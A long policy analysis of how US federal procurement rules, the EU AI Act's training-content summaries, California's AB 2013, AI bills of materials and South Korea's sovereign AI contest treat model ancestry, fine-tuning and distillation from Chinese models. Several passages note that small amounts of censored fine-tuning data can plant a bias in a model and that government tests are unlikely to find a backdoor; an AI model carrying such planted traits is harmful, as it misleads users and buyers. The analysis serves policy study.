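Under the June draft, a descendant of a Mistral model would not raise the problem of adversary control, although it might still not count as having a US developer. The draft therefore treated French and Chinese ancestors differently, which the March ban had not done. The distinction still depended on who had made a model and who could control it, so passing every security test would not have changed the status of a Qwen descendant.

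A contractor could not be sure how strict the criteria were. "Maximize" suggests a preference, which would let an agency accept a Qwen descendant if nothing else was suitable. But Letson and colleagues describe the criterion on adversary control as absolute, one that a core model "cannot" fail. They also note that GSA put the criteria in the section on "Unbiased AI Principles", and that the government could terminate a contract for cause if the contractor did not comply with those principles.

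The draft gave GSA few ways to check a model's ancestry for itself. Contractors did not have to disclose model weights or trade secrets, so officials could not have demanded the weights for a fingerprint test. A supplier might also have argued that the identity of its base model was a trade secret.

### What the industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026) gives the fullest criticism of the draft's approach to ancestry. The alliance is a trade association whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Cisco.

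BSA wrote that AI models have a "hidden lineage" because developers routinely fine-tune, distil and relabel models, often without documenting the connections. It said a contractor would have to perform "deep-layer forensic analysis on model weights", which might not give a definite answer. BSA is partly right, because no test of weights can reveal a teacher model that supplied only training text, and many contractors never get the weights. But it exaggerates the difficulty for contractors who do have them, since tests for shared weights are fairly reliable and Cisco, a BSA member, offers a free tool for them.

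The draft did not define where the analysis of a model's lineage should stop. This was BSA's other main complaint, and it is more serious because better tests would not solve it. Fine-tuning, distillation and synthetic data leave different amounts of an earlier model in a later one, so a contractor, a contracting officer and an auditor could examine the same records and reach different conclusions. For example, Cursor supplied most of the compute for Composer 2.5 but started from Moonshot's weights, so a reviewer could call the model mostly American based on its compute or a modified Kimi based on its weights. Some NVIDIA models raise a different question, because they started from NVIDIA's own weights but were trained partly on text that Qwen models generated.

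BSA wanted GSA to explicitly allow foreign open-weight models if the product met the usual security and data protection requirements. Those requirements would protect an agency's data from a foreign publisher, but they would not address inherited flaws such as a tendency to write insecure code.

Other companies objected to how the clause assigned responsibility. The June draft required a prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government, to pass obligations on to its suppliers, a practice called flow-down. It set separate obligations for a model's developer, operator, integrator and service provider. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), an article in the trade publication FedScoop, describes two opposite problems that this caused.

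NVIDIA objected on behalf of developers that publish open models. Such a developer may never meet the contractor or receive any government data, so it has no reason to accept the obligations and no way to carry them out. If the clause required the developer's agreement, agencies could not use its models. Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its platform, objected that a platform provider would have to answer for models it did not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft was also concerned about open and third-party models.

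NVIDIA supported its comment with a July letter it had signed with more than 230 other companies, including Microsoft, Palantir, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter argued that open-weight models keep users from becoming dependent on one provider, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. These are reasons to buy open-weight models in general, but they do not show that an agency should accept a Chinese one when an American one would do.

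Two trade groups wanted GSA to keep some screening but base it on risk. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, welcomed the move towards risk-based screening of foreign ownership but considered the obligations for open-weight developers unworkable (PSC (2026)). ACT (2026), a technology trade group, proposed replacing the absolute language on foreign components with a standard modelled on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It also asked GSA to exempt open-weight developers that do not host services.

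### What GSA changed

GSA announced the final text in memo RGO-2026-01 on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts. The clause is a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it before completing a formal rulemaking. Officials can also add it to existing contracts, as Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

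The final clause applies only when the government is buying AI. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It normally does not apply to models that contractors use only on their internal systems. This largely answers BSA's worry that companies would have to stop testing foreign models in their own research. A contractor could also use a Chinese model to help write a payroll program without breaching this clause, although the DeepSeek order might forbid it if the model was DeepSeek's.

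GSA kept requirements on origin. Wiley refers to parts of the final clause on a model's "origin, ownership, jurisdiction, or foreign control" but does not quote them, so the June criteria remain the best guide to what they require, though GSA may have reworded them. The wording could decide whether an agency may buy a retrained Qwen model. If GSA kept the word "maximize", a contractor could argue that no suitable American alternative existed, but that argument would fail if the clause now forbids adversary control outright.

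The final clause also requires contractors to share information in several situations:

- They must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours.
- They must report within seven days a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less accurate.
- On request, they must provide documentation and explain how they tested for bias.

None of these provisions requires naming a model's ancestors. The seven-day rule could reveal a change of base model, but only if the new base made the product worse.

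The clause addresses inherited behaviour more directly by letting the government test the model. Officials may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. The March draft specified that they would test the system as deployed for government users. This is sensible, because quantization changed how Perplexity's R1 1776-70B behaved. Such tests would treat American and Chinese models alike, but would be unlikely to find a backdoor.

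Most early reactions concerned political neutrality and government data rather than ancestry. A July 2025 executive order had told agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and GSA removed most references to these principles from the clause. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test for bias but objected that "ideological content" could mean almost anything. This vagueness is a weakness in a test for inherited slant, because an official could reject a model for repeating Beijing's position on Taiwan or for giving answers the current administration dislikes.

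The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but thought parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Microsoft declined to comment on the final text, and neither NVIDIA nor Palantir replied to FedScoop.

### Fully open, open-weight and open-source

The final clause defines three kinds of open AI. For two of them, prime contractors do not have to pass the requirements on origin and foreign control down to suppliers.

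| Term in the clause | What the public can obtain | Example | Must the contractor pass on the origin requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully Open Model | The architecture, weights, code, and all training, validation and test data | A research model whose developer publishes everything on this list | No |
| Open-LLM Component | Source code that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute | Open-source software for running a model | No |
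| Open-Weight Model | The weights, but not the training code and data | Qwen2.5, Kimi K2.5 or Meta's Llama 3 | Yes |

A fine-tuned Qwen or Kimi model is an Open-Weight Model if its developer publishes the new weights. Publishing the fine-tuning data as well would not make it a Fully Open Model, because the public would still lack the data that Alibaba or Moonshot used to train the original model. AceReason-Nemotron-7B is not a Fully Open Model for this reason, even though NVIDIA used public data for its own training step.

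If the developer keeps the new weights private, as Cursor did with Composer 2, the finished model fits none of the three definitions and gets no exception. A supplier might argue that the Qwen weights inside its product are an Open-LLM Component, since Alibaba releases many Qwen weights on permissive terms. That argument is weak because weights are not source code and GSA created a separate category for models whose developers publish only the weights.

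These definitions depend on what a developer publishes, not on its nationality. If a Chinese developer released all its data and code, its model would be a Fully Open Model, while Llama 3 is only an Open-Weight Model. The distinction is somewhat useful for judging risk, because several methods for finding hidden traits need the training data, and anyone can apply them to a fully open model. But even with the data, an auditor may miss a problem, as the filters that Draganov and colleagues tested did.

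The missing exception will matter much more for Chinese open-weight models than for American ones. A supplier that uses Qwen may be unable to accept the origin requirements, while one that uses Llama can accept them easily because Meta is an American company.

### How the obligations pass to suppliers

Under the final clause, obligations pass to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Suppose a prime contractor sells an agency a document assistant, and a smaller American company runs the underlying model, a fine-tuned Qwen, on its servers. The smaller company handles the agency's documents, so the prime contractor must pass the clause on to it, including the requirements on origin and foreign control. If the smaller company ran a Fully Open Model instead, the prime contractor could omit those requirements but would still have to pass on the rules about protecting data.

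Alibaba has no obligations in either case, because it supplies nothing under the contract and never sees the documents. This change probably helps NVIDIA more than the exception for open models does. NVIDIA had written that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and a company that only publishes weights no longer has to accept them. Palantir got less of what it wanted, because a platform provider that handles government data still has duties even if another company made the model.

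The exception for open models means the prime contractor does not have to pass certain requirements on to others, but it does not clearly excuse the contractor from meeting them itself. Will notes that the prime contractor remains responsible for implementing the clause. A company that sold an agency a fully open model from China could therefore still have to show that the model met the requirements on foreign control.

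### Contractors who cannot trace a model

A contractor must use its "best efforts" to vet subcontractors, and must show that it has complied. Wiley lists the evidence a contractor needs: contracts that pass on the obligations, signed attestations from subcontractors, and records of its own checks. Because the vetting duty requires only best efforts, a contractor that investigated properly but missed a distant ancestor of the model would have a good defence against a charge of choosing its supplier carelessly. It is less clear that this would excuse the contractor if the model breached the requirements on origin.

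The investigation required will depend on the product. Reading the model cards may be enough for AceReason-Nemotron-7B, while an undocumented model would require comparing weights. With a hosted model, the contractor would rely mainly on the supplier's statements.

Federal tests may not help the contractor much. In August, White House officials said that the government would review only closed models for security risks for now, according to a New York Times report that Will cites. NIST's AI centre has tested several Chinese open-weight models, but these are unlikely to include the version that a contractor's supplier has modified.

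If a contractor's mistake leads the government to terminate an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the model. GSA has capped this payment at 25% of the order's value, so on a $2 million order it would be at most $500,000, in addition to the lost business.

Even so, the clause gives suppliers a stronger reason to disclose ancestry. Cursor could launch Composer 2 without naming Kimi because no customer had a contract that required it to disclose the model's origin. A company selling a similar product to a federal agency would have to accept the origin requirements or sign a statement that it had met them. That statement is useful only if the contractor asks the right question, however. A supplier in Cursor's position could honestly say yes if asked whether an American company developed the model. A contractor that wants to know about Kimi should ask whose weights the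 supplier started from and which models generated its training data.

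## Disclosure rules in the European Union and California

The European Union requires developers of large models to publish much of the ancestry information that a US federal contractor would have to request from its suppliers. It does not keep a model off the market because of the ancestry its developer discloses, so a developer that names Qwen as an ancestor complies just as well as one that names Llama. California's law applies to more developers but requires much less information about ancestry.

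### Who can read which document

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. They bind a model's provider, the company that develops the model (or has it developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for which models count. A model counts if it generates language, images or video and was trained using more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), about the amount used to train a model with a billion weights. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much computing was used to train it.

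Under Article 53 of the act, a provider has to prepare three documents, each for different readers.

| Document | Who can read it | What it contains about ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request; national authorities can ask the office to obtain it | The training process and the provenance of the data, with no separate entry for parent or teacher models |
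| Documentation for downstream developers (Annex XII) | Companies that want to build the model into their own products | The type and provenance of the training data, with no separate entry for parent or teacher models |
| Summary of training content | Anyone | The names of parent models and of models that generated synthetic data |

A provider can show that it meets these duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories to its transparency chapter agree to keep a Model Documentation Form up to date. The form covers the models that a provider modified or fine-tuned, as well as the methods and models used to generate synthetic data. It also marks which items go to downstream developers and which go only to the authorities. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI has signed the code, xAI has signed only its safety and security chapter,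 and NVIDIA has not signed.

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the article's text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to it.

### The questions about parents and teachers

Providers must write the public summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, issued in July 2025. The template's "Model dependencies" field applies "if the model is the result of a modification, including fine-tuning" of a general-purpose model already on the EU market. The provider must name that model and link to its summary if there is one.

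A later section of the template requires providers that used synthetic data to "specify the general-purpose AI model(s) used to generate the synthetic data" if those models are on the market. For other models, such as a company's unreleased ones, providers must give some information, including a general description of those models' training data if they know it and readers need it.

The synthetic-data section covers distillation and feedback from a model during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek would therefore have to name DeepSeek-V3 as the source of preference judgments used to train R1. The section does not cover models that a developer used only to clean or enrich data, so NVIDIA could probably omit that it used R1 to select exercises for AceReason-Nemotron-7B. That omission is reasonable because R1 generated none of the text in that step.

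The Commission designed the template mainly for copyright holders, who want to know whether a developer used their work. In its notice's discussion of the summary's aims, the Commission mentions distillation only as something companies may want to know about to understand how others have used their models. This probably explains why the template omits some information that a buyer worried about inherited traits would want.

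One gap is that a developer that trains on a public dataset someone else generated with R1 reports it in a different section, where it does not have to name R1. The developer has to name the dataset only if the dataset is "large", meaning more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training. For a developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the limit would be 300 billion tokens. A published dataset of 800,000 reasoning samples, about as many as DeepSeek used for its distilled models, would contain 8 billion tokens if each sample had 10,000. That is 0.08% of the total, so the developer could describe the dataset in general terms without naming it. Yet Naseh and colleagues needed only ten censored answers to teach a Qwen model to censor most questions about Taiwan.

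The template also does not require providers to say how much text each teacher model generated. A model trained mainly on R1's output and one trained on a few thousand R1 answers could have identical entries.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model usually does not have to publish a summary at all. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a provider only if its modification is large. If the original developer used *B* operations to train the model and the modifier uses *M*, the modifier becomes a provider when

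*M* > *B*/3.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the legal test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission will judge this case by case, but once a modifier's computing passes the one-third mark, it will generally presume that the change is significant. The guidelines do not bind providers or the courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

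Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 10²⁴. The table compares two companies that modify this model and a third that trains a small model from scratch.

| Company | What it does | Operations | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fine-tunes the base model | 6 × 10²³, or 20% of the original | Nothing under Article 53 |
| B | Retrains the base model more heavily | 1.2 × 10²⁴, or 40% of the original | The name of the base model and a summary of the data it added |
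| C | Trains its own small model | 2 × 10²³ | A summary of all its training data |

Company A does not have to disclose which model it started from, what data it added or which models generated that data, and it does not have to prepare technical documentation. Company C has to do all of these things, although it used only a third as much computing. The larger the base model, the more a company can change it without having to disclose the changes.

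If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines replace *B* with a fixed figure. For most models this is 10²³, so the threshold falls to about 3.3 × 10²². A base-model developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore make its customers more likely to have to publish.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the threshold applies only to downstream companies. An original developer that keeps training its own model is still working on the same model, so it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change the summary materially.

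### What the threshold leaves out

DeepSeek's distilled models would fall far below the threshold if DeepSeek released them today. For two models of the same size, training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. If each of the 800,000 samples had 10,000 tokens and DeepSeek went through them three times, the training would cover

800,000 × 10,000 × 3 = 24 billion tokens.

Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on more than a trillion tokens of mathematics after its general training. DeepSeek's share of the computing would be at most 2.4%, not counting what R1 used to write the samples. DeepSeek would have no duty to name Qwen as the parent of its distilled model or R1 as the teacher, though it has named both in its model card.

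Cursor, by contrast, said it used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as went into the base model, or nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model and Cursor offers it in the EU, Cursor should have published a summary naming Kimi K2.5 when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor might argue that a programming model is too narrow to count, but the Commission treats code as text, and a model that can plan and write software can usually do many other things.

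Compute is a reasonable measure of a modifier's work but a poor measure of what a buyer needs to know. Merging two models takes very little compute, so someone who publishes a merge doesn't have to disclose the parent models. Perplexity changed how R1 answered questions on hundreds of censored topics by training it on 40,000 prompts, which would also take far too little compute to make Perplexity a provider.

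The rule can also leave gaps in the record of a model's ancestry. A provider that heavily retrained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would have to name that model but not trace its ancestry. DeepSeek, as a small modifier, would not have to publish a summary for the provider to link to, so the required documents alone would not lead a reader back to Alibaba. Similarly, three companies could modify the same model in turn, each adding 30% of the original compute, and none would have to publish anything.

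The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. This is a good reason to excuse a small company from writing a full summary, but a weaker one for excusing it from naming its base model, which takes one line.

### Open models

The act does not require the two non-public documents for some open models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. According to the Commission's FAQ, the developer also must not charge for the model. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary.

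This exemption is more generous than the exception in the US General Services Administration's clause, and many Qwen models could qualify for it. For those models, the public summary may be the only document in which the law requires the developer to name a parent or teacher model.

Open developers lose the exemption if their model poses "systemic risk". The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties address dangerous behaviour more directly than the summary does, and apply regardless of the model's ancestry.

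### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. This deadline covers DeepSeek-R1 and the models distilled from it.

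Many providers waited for enforcement to begin. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, as described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. None came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is marked as the first version and dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began.

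The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin where two of these researchers work, has kept counting.

| Date in 2026 | Summaries found | Models that seemed to need one but had none |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5, including Microsoft's document | Not counted |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December | 80 | 46 |

The December figures come from AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also notes that the AI Office is investigating whether providers have complied. The number of missing summaries rose partly because the group examined more models. The group's lists are still incomplete. They include xAI's Grok 4.5 but neither Composer nor any model from Alibaba or Moonshot, so a developer that builds on Qwen or Kimi may have no summary to link to. In August the group had found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. By December it had also found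 summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent.

### What the summaries reveal

NVIDIA has published the most detailed account of teacher models. Its August 2026 summary for the Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models lists 66 models from other developers that generated synthetic data, with variants grouped under one name counted once.

| Developer | Number of models listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 24 | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
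| DeepSeek | 10 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
| Mistral | 8 | Mixtral-8x22B |
| Microsoft | 5 | phi-4 |
| Google | 4 | Gemini 3 |
| Z.ai | 4 | GLM-5 |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | Kimi-K2.5 |
| MiniMax | 3 | MiniMax-M2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | gpt-oss-120b |
| Others | 3 | Ring-1T |

Two-thirds of these models come from five Chinese companies. NVIDIA also states that the main Nemotron 3 models are "not fine-tunes or modifications of a previously placed general-purpose AI model". A buyer therefore learns that NVIDIA trained its own weights but relied heavily on other companies' models. The list makes it more plausible, but does not prove, that text from Qwen explains why the outputs of some models built on NVIDIA's own weights resemble Qwen's.

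The list covers a family of models, some of which also handle images and sound. It does not show which teacher contributed to which model or how much text each teacher generated. A security team could not tell from the list whether R1 generated half of a model's programming examples or almost none.

NVIDIA also names eleven unreleased teachers of its own, such as "NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Ultra-Teacher-STEM". Their names suggest that they may share starting weights with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Shared starting weights make subliminal transfer more likely, so these teachers may matter more than the foreign ones. NVIDIA describes only their data and what each was good at, because the template does not require a provider to name the checkpoint a teacher started from.

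An ordinary product page is much less informative than the EU summary. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for a smaller model in the family says "Improved using Qwen", a phrase that some Qwen licences require. The EU summary shows how many Qwen models that phrase can cover.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is vaguer. It identifies the teachers as OpenAI's own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4", so there may be others. GPT-5.6 comes in several versions (Luna, Terra and Sol), and OpenAI does not specify which it used. OpenAI also states that "specialized internal and third-party models" generated data, but names none of them. The template requires OpenAI to name any of those third-party models that are general-purpose models on the market.

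OpenAI also states that it did not make GPT-6 Astra by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. If so, GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to share starting weights with the GPT-5 models that taught it, which lowers the risk of subliminal transfer. They could still share starting weights if they all descend from a checkpoint that OpenAI never released.

Anthropic discloses less about teacher models. AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's summary does not list the models that generated synthetic data, so a buyer cannot learn from it whether Opus 5 was trained on the output of an older Claude model or a competitor's model.

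Smaller developers have often been clearer about their parent models. The Polish project SpeakLeash describes its Bielik model as a fine-tuned version of a Mistral model. Hugging Face mistakenly listed SmolLM3's publicly available teacher models in the field for unreleased ones, but readers could still find their names.

Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest. Blankvoort and colleagues gave its section on synthetic and other data 9% for transparency and 0% for usefulness. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-4 is more helpful because it discusses GPT-4 as the model's teacher. Phi-4 came out before August 2025, so Microsoft still has time to publish a proper summary.

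The group's grades are only a rough guide to ancestry for buyers, because most of the 242 measures they combine concern other matters, such as copyright and web crawling. NVIDIA's summary, with its long list of teacher models, got a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, while OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+. Bria's summary for Bria 3.2 got a B+ and an A+, but Bria trained the model only on licensed data, so it had much less to explain.

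Even finding a summary can be difficult, and the EU has no central register of them. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, describes having to extract SmolLM3's answers from the source code of a web application. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page, away from its model documentation.

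There is also no routine check that the answers are true. Maynard notes that providers make all the statements themselves, without an outside audit. A fingerprint test could expose an open-weight model's undisclosed parent, but not a teacher model that supplied only training text. The AI Office could request the technical documentation and compare it with the summary, though both come from the same company.

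Full disclosure can also harm the developer that provides it. If US officials read the order against DeepSeek as broadly as possible, NVIDIA's own list would be enough to make civilian agencies remove Nemotron 3 models. A competitor that wrote only "third-party models" would be harder to catch. The EU's rule will work better for buyers if the AI Office insists that every developer give names, so that the most open developers are not at a disadvantage.

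### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that a developer makes available to Californians, whether or not they pay. The developer must post on its website a general summary of its training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when it collected them.

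California's law only requires a developer to state whether it used synthetic data to develop the system. The developer may explain why it did, but does not have to name the model that generated the data. It also does not have to disclose a base model. OpenAI could simply answer "yes" on synthetic data in California, while the EU's template requires it to name GPT-5.6.

However, California's law has no compute threshold, and it also applies to a "substantial modification", which includes fine-tuning that materially changes what a system can do or how well it performs. Company A in the earlier example would publish nothing in the EU but would have to post a summary in California if it offered its product to the public there. That summary could leave out the base model, so neither law would make company A say whether it had started from Qwen, Llama or Mistral.

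Copyright disputes strongly influenced both laws. CSPLA (2024) is a report by France's advisory council on literary and artistic property about what the EU template should contain, and it includes AB 2013 as an annex.

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have posted notices under AB 2013 that describe their data in broad categories. xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The dispute is mainly about datasets. A state that required developers to name parent models would have a stronger case, because the name of a base model reveals much less about a company's methods than a list of its data does.

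### AI bills of materials

A summary written for the public is hard for a computer to search. An AI bill of materials is easier to search because it is a structured list of the models, datasets and software used to make an AI system. If researchers found a serious flaw in Qwen2.5-14B, a company with such lists for all its products could search them for the model's descendants within minutes, which it could not do with 80 PDF files and web pages.

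The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX from the software-security foundation OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, can both describe AI models. Hugging Face lets developers record a model's parents in labels on its model card, but these labels are not a full bill of materials.

| Relationship | CycloneDX 1.6 | SPDX 3.0 | Hugging Face labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | An "ancestors" list in the model's pedigree | A "descendantOf" link to the base model | A "base_model" label |
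| Merge | Several ancestors | Several "descendantOf" links | Several base models, with the relation "merge" |
| Teacher | No dedicated field, but the developer can add a note | A "generates" link from teacher to dataset and a "trainedOn" link from student to dataset | No dedicated label |

For AceReason-Nemotron-7B, a CycloneDX file could list DeepSeek's distilled model as an ancestor, followed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. An SPDX file could also show that R1 generated the data DeepSeek used to train its distilled model. These formats can record a longer chain than the EU's template requires, but a developer can leave the fields empty and still produce a valid file.

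Governments have been trying to agree on the minimum contents of such a list. In 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group published a shared vision for AI bills of materials. In August of that year, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published draft minimum elements for software in general. Both documents are voluntary guidance.

Neither the AI Act nor AB 2013 requires an AI bill of materials. The closest legal duty is in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require makers of software and connected devices to keep a bill of materials from December 2027. It must cover at least the product's top-level components, and authorities can ask to see it, but the maker does not have to publish it. A manufacturer that built AceReason-Nemotron-7B into a product might have to list the model, but could leave out DeepSeek and Alibaba.

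## South Korea's sovereign AI contest and China's registration rule

South Korea's government funds domestic AI models through a contest and disqualifies entries that contain another developer's trained weights, because it wants Korean companies to be able to train models themselves. In 2024 China's standards body told companies to build public AI services only on models filed with the authorities, who want to control political content. The current standard no longer contains that instruction, but the filing system still gives companies a reason to choose an approved base model.

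### The Korean contest

South Korea announced the Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, describe it as a tournament with a government budget of about $350 million. The government chose five teams from 15 applicants: Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the startup Upstage. It gave them data and rented about 3,000 advanced chips for LG AI Research, NC AI and Upstage. It planned to eliminate one team roughly every six months until two remained.

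The Ministry of Science and ICT wanted a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pretraining, according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. Koreans call this requirement "from scratch". A fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify, however well it performed. The requirement would exclude Cursor's Composer 2 because it was built on Moonshot's weights, even though Cursor supplied about three-quarters of the computing. It was less clear how the requirement applied to smaller parts of a model.

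### The accusation against Upstage

Shortly before the first evaluation in January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that Upstage had fine-tuned a Chinese model. Ko had compared the LayerNorm weights of Upstage's Solar Open 100B with those of Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. LayerNorm is a component that keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range. KoreaTechDesk gives the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights as 96.8%, while Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* gives it as 0.99.

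Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, point in the same direction:

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

It is a poor test here because LayerNorm weights are mostly positive and close together in many models. Suppose that the weights in both models have mean *m* and standard deviation *σ*, and that their deviations from the mean are unrelated. The similarity is then about

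*m*² / (*m*² + *σ*²).

This gives 0.99 if *σ* is 10% of *m*, and 0.97 if it is 18%. Unrelated models could therefore produce either reported figure. In its second analysis, Sionic AI acknowledged that the score meant little without a baseline from other pairs of models. The accusation against Huawei's Pangu had a similar weakness.

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a verification meeting in Seoul and called the resemblance a statistical illusion. According to Digital Today, Kim noted that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model and argued that the other 99.9996% was completely different. The small share weakens Ko's case, but it does not show that the other weights are different, because Ko's comparison did not cover them.

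The ministry cleared Upstage. In a briefing translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said officials had checked the technical reports of every team except Naver and confirmed that those teams had designed and trained their own models. Some experts criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other people's work, but considered this an ethical shortcoming rather than a reason to fail either team.

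### Naver's encoder

Naver's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B contained a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder is a separate network that turns images or sound into numbers a language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Alibaba's. Naver admitted using the encoder, so nobody had to rely on the score. Naver's technical report had already stated that the model's video and audio encoders used an existing open model's weights.

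On 15 January the ministry eliminated both Naver and NC AI (*Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, The Korea Times, 2026). NC AI had fallen short on benchmarks, but Naver had passed them and, according to The Asia Business Daily, would not have been eliminated on scores alone. Ryu explained that a sovereign model's developer must initialise the weights, normally to random values, and then train them. Naver had instead kept the encoder's weights frozen as Alibaba had trained them.

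Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was only a small part of the model. Ryu said this explanation came too late for the evaluators to consider, and that Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand. But Kan and colleagues report that the teams had already submitted their models when the government decided that the rule covered auxiliary components. That is a fair criticism of a rule that can end a company's participation. Ryu promised a more specific standard for later rounds.

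Naver declined to enter again. In June 2026 it presented its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). This makes it more plausible that Naver could replace Alibaba's encoder, as it claimed, but does not show that Naver had an equally good one in January.

The ministry's reliance on technical reports also favours teams that disclose less. Naver had documented the borrowed weights itself. A team that had not disclosed such weights might have passed unless officials had also run fingerprint tests on its encoders and other small parts.

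### What a developer may reuse

Ryu encouraged the teams to use open-source work but objected to "free-riding on someone else's training experience".

| What the team reuses | Does the finished model contain foreign trained weights? | Status under Ryu's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An architecture | No | Allowed |
| An encoder's design, with weights the team trains from the start | No | Allowed |
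| A tokenizer | No | Not discussed, but probably allowed |
| An encoder with its original weights | Yes | Not allowed |
| An encoder's weights, after further training | Yes, in altered form | Unclear |
| Training text written by a foreign model | No | Unclear |

A retrained foreign encoder is a hard case because Ryu gave two tests. It would fail the requirement to initialise the weights, but it would avoid the specific objection to Naver's encoder, which was that Naver had not updated it. Ryu said later evaluations would give more credit for more direct training, which suggests a sliding scale. The ministry would then need to decide how much retraining makes a borrowed part a team's own, much as the European Union had to decide when someone who modifies a model counts as a provider.

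Training text is a bigger gap, because a team could start from random weights, train them largely on Qwen's answers and still satisfy the requirement on weights. The Asia Business Daily reports that the government also expected teams to retrain with proprietary data, but a company might describe text it generated with Qwen as proprietary. If some of those answers were censored, the model could learn to avoid subjects that Beijing censors and still count as Korean.

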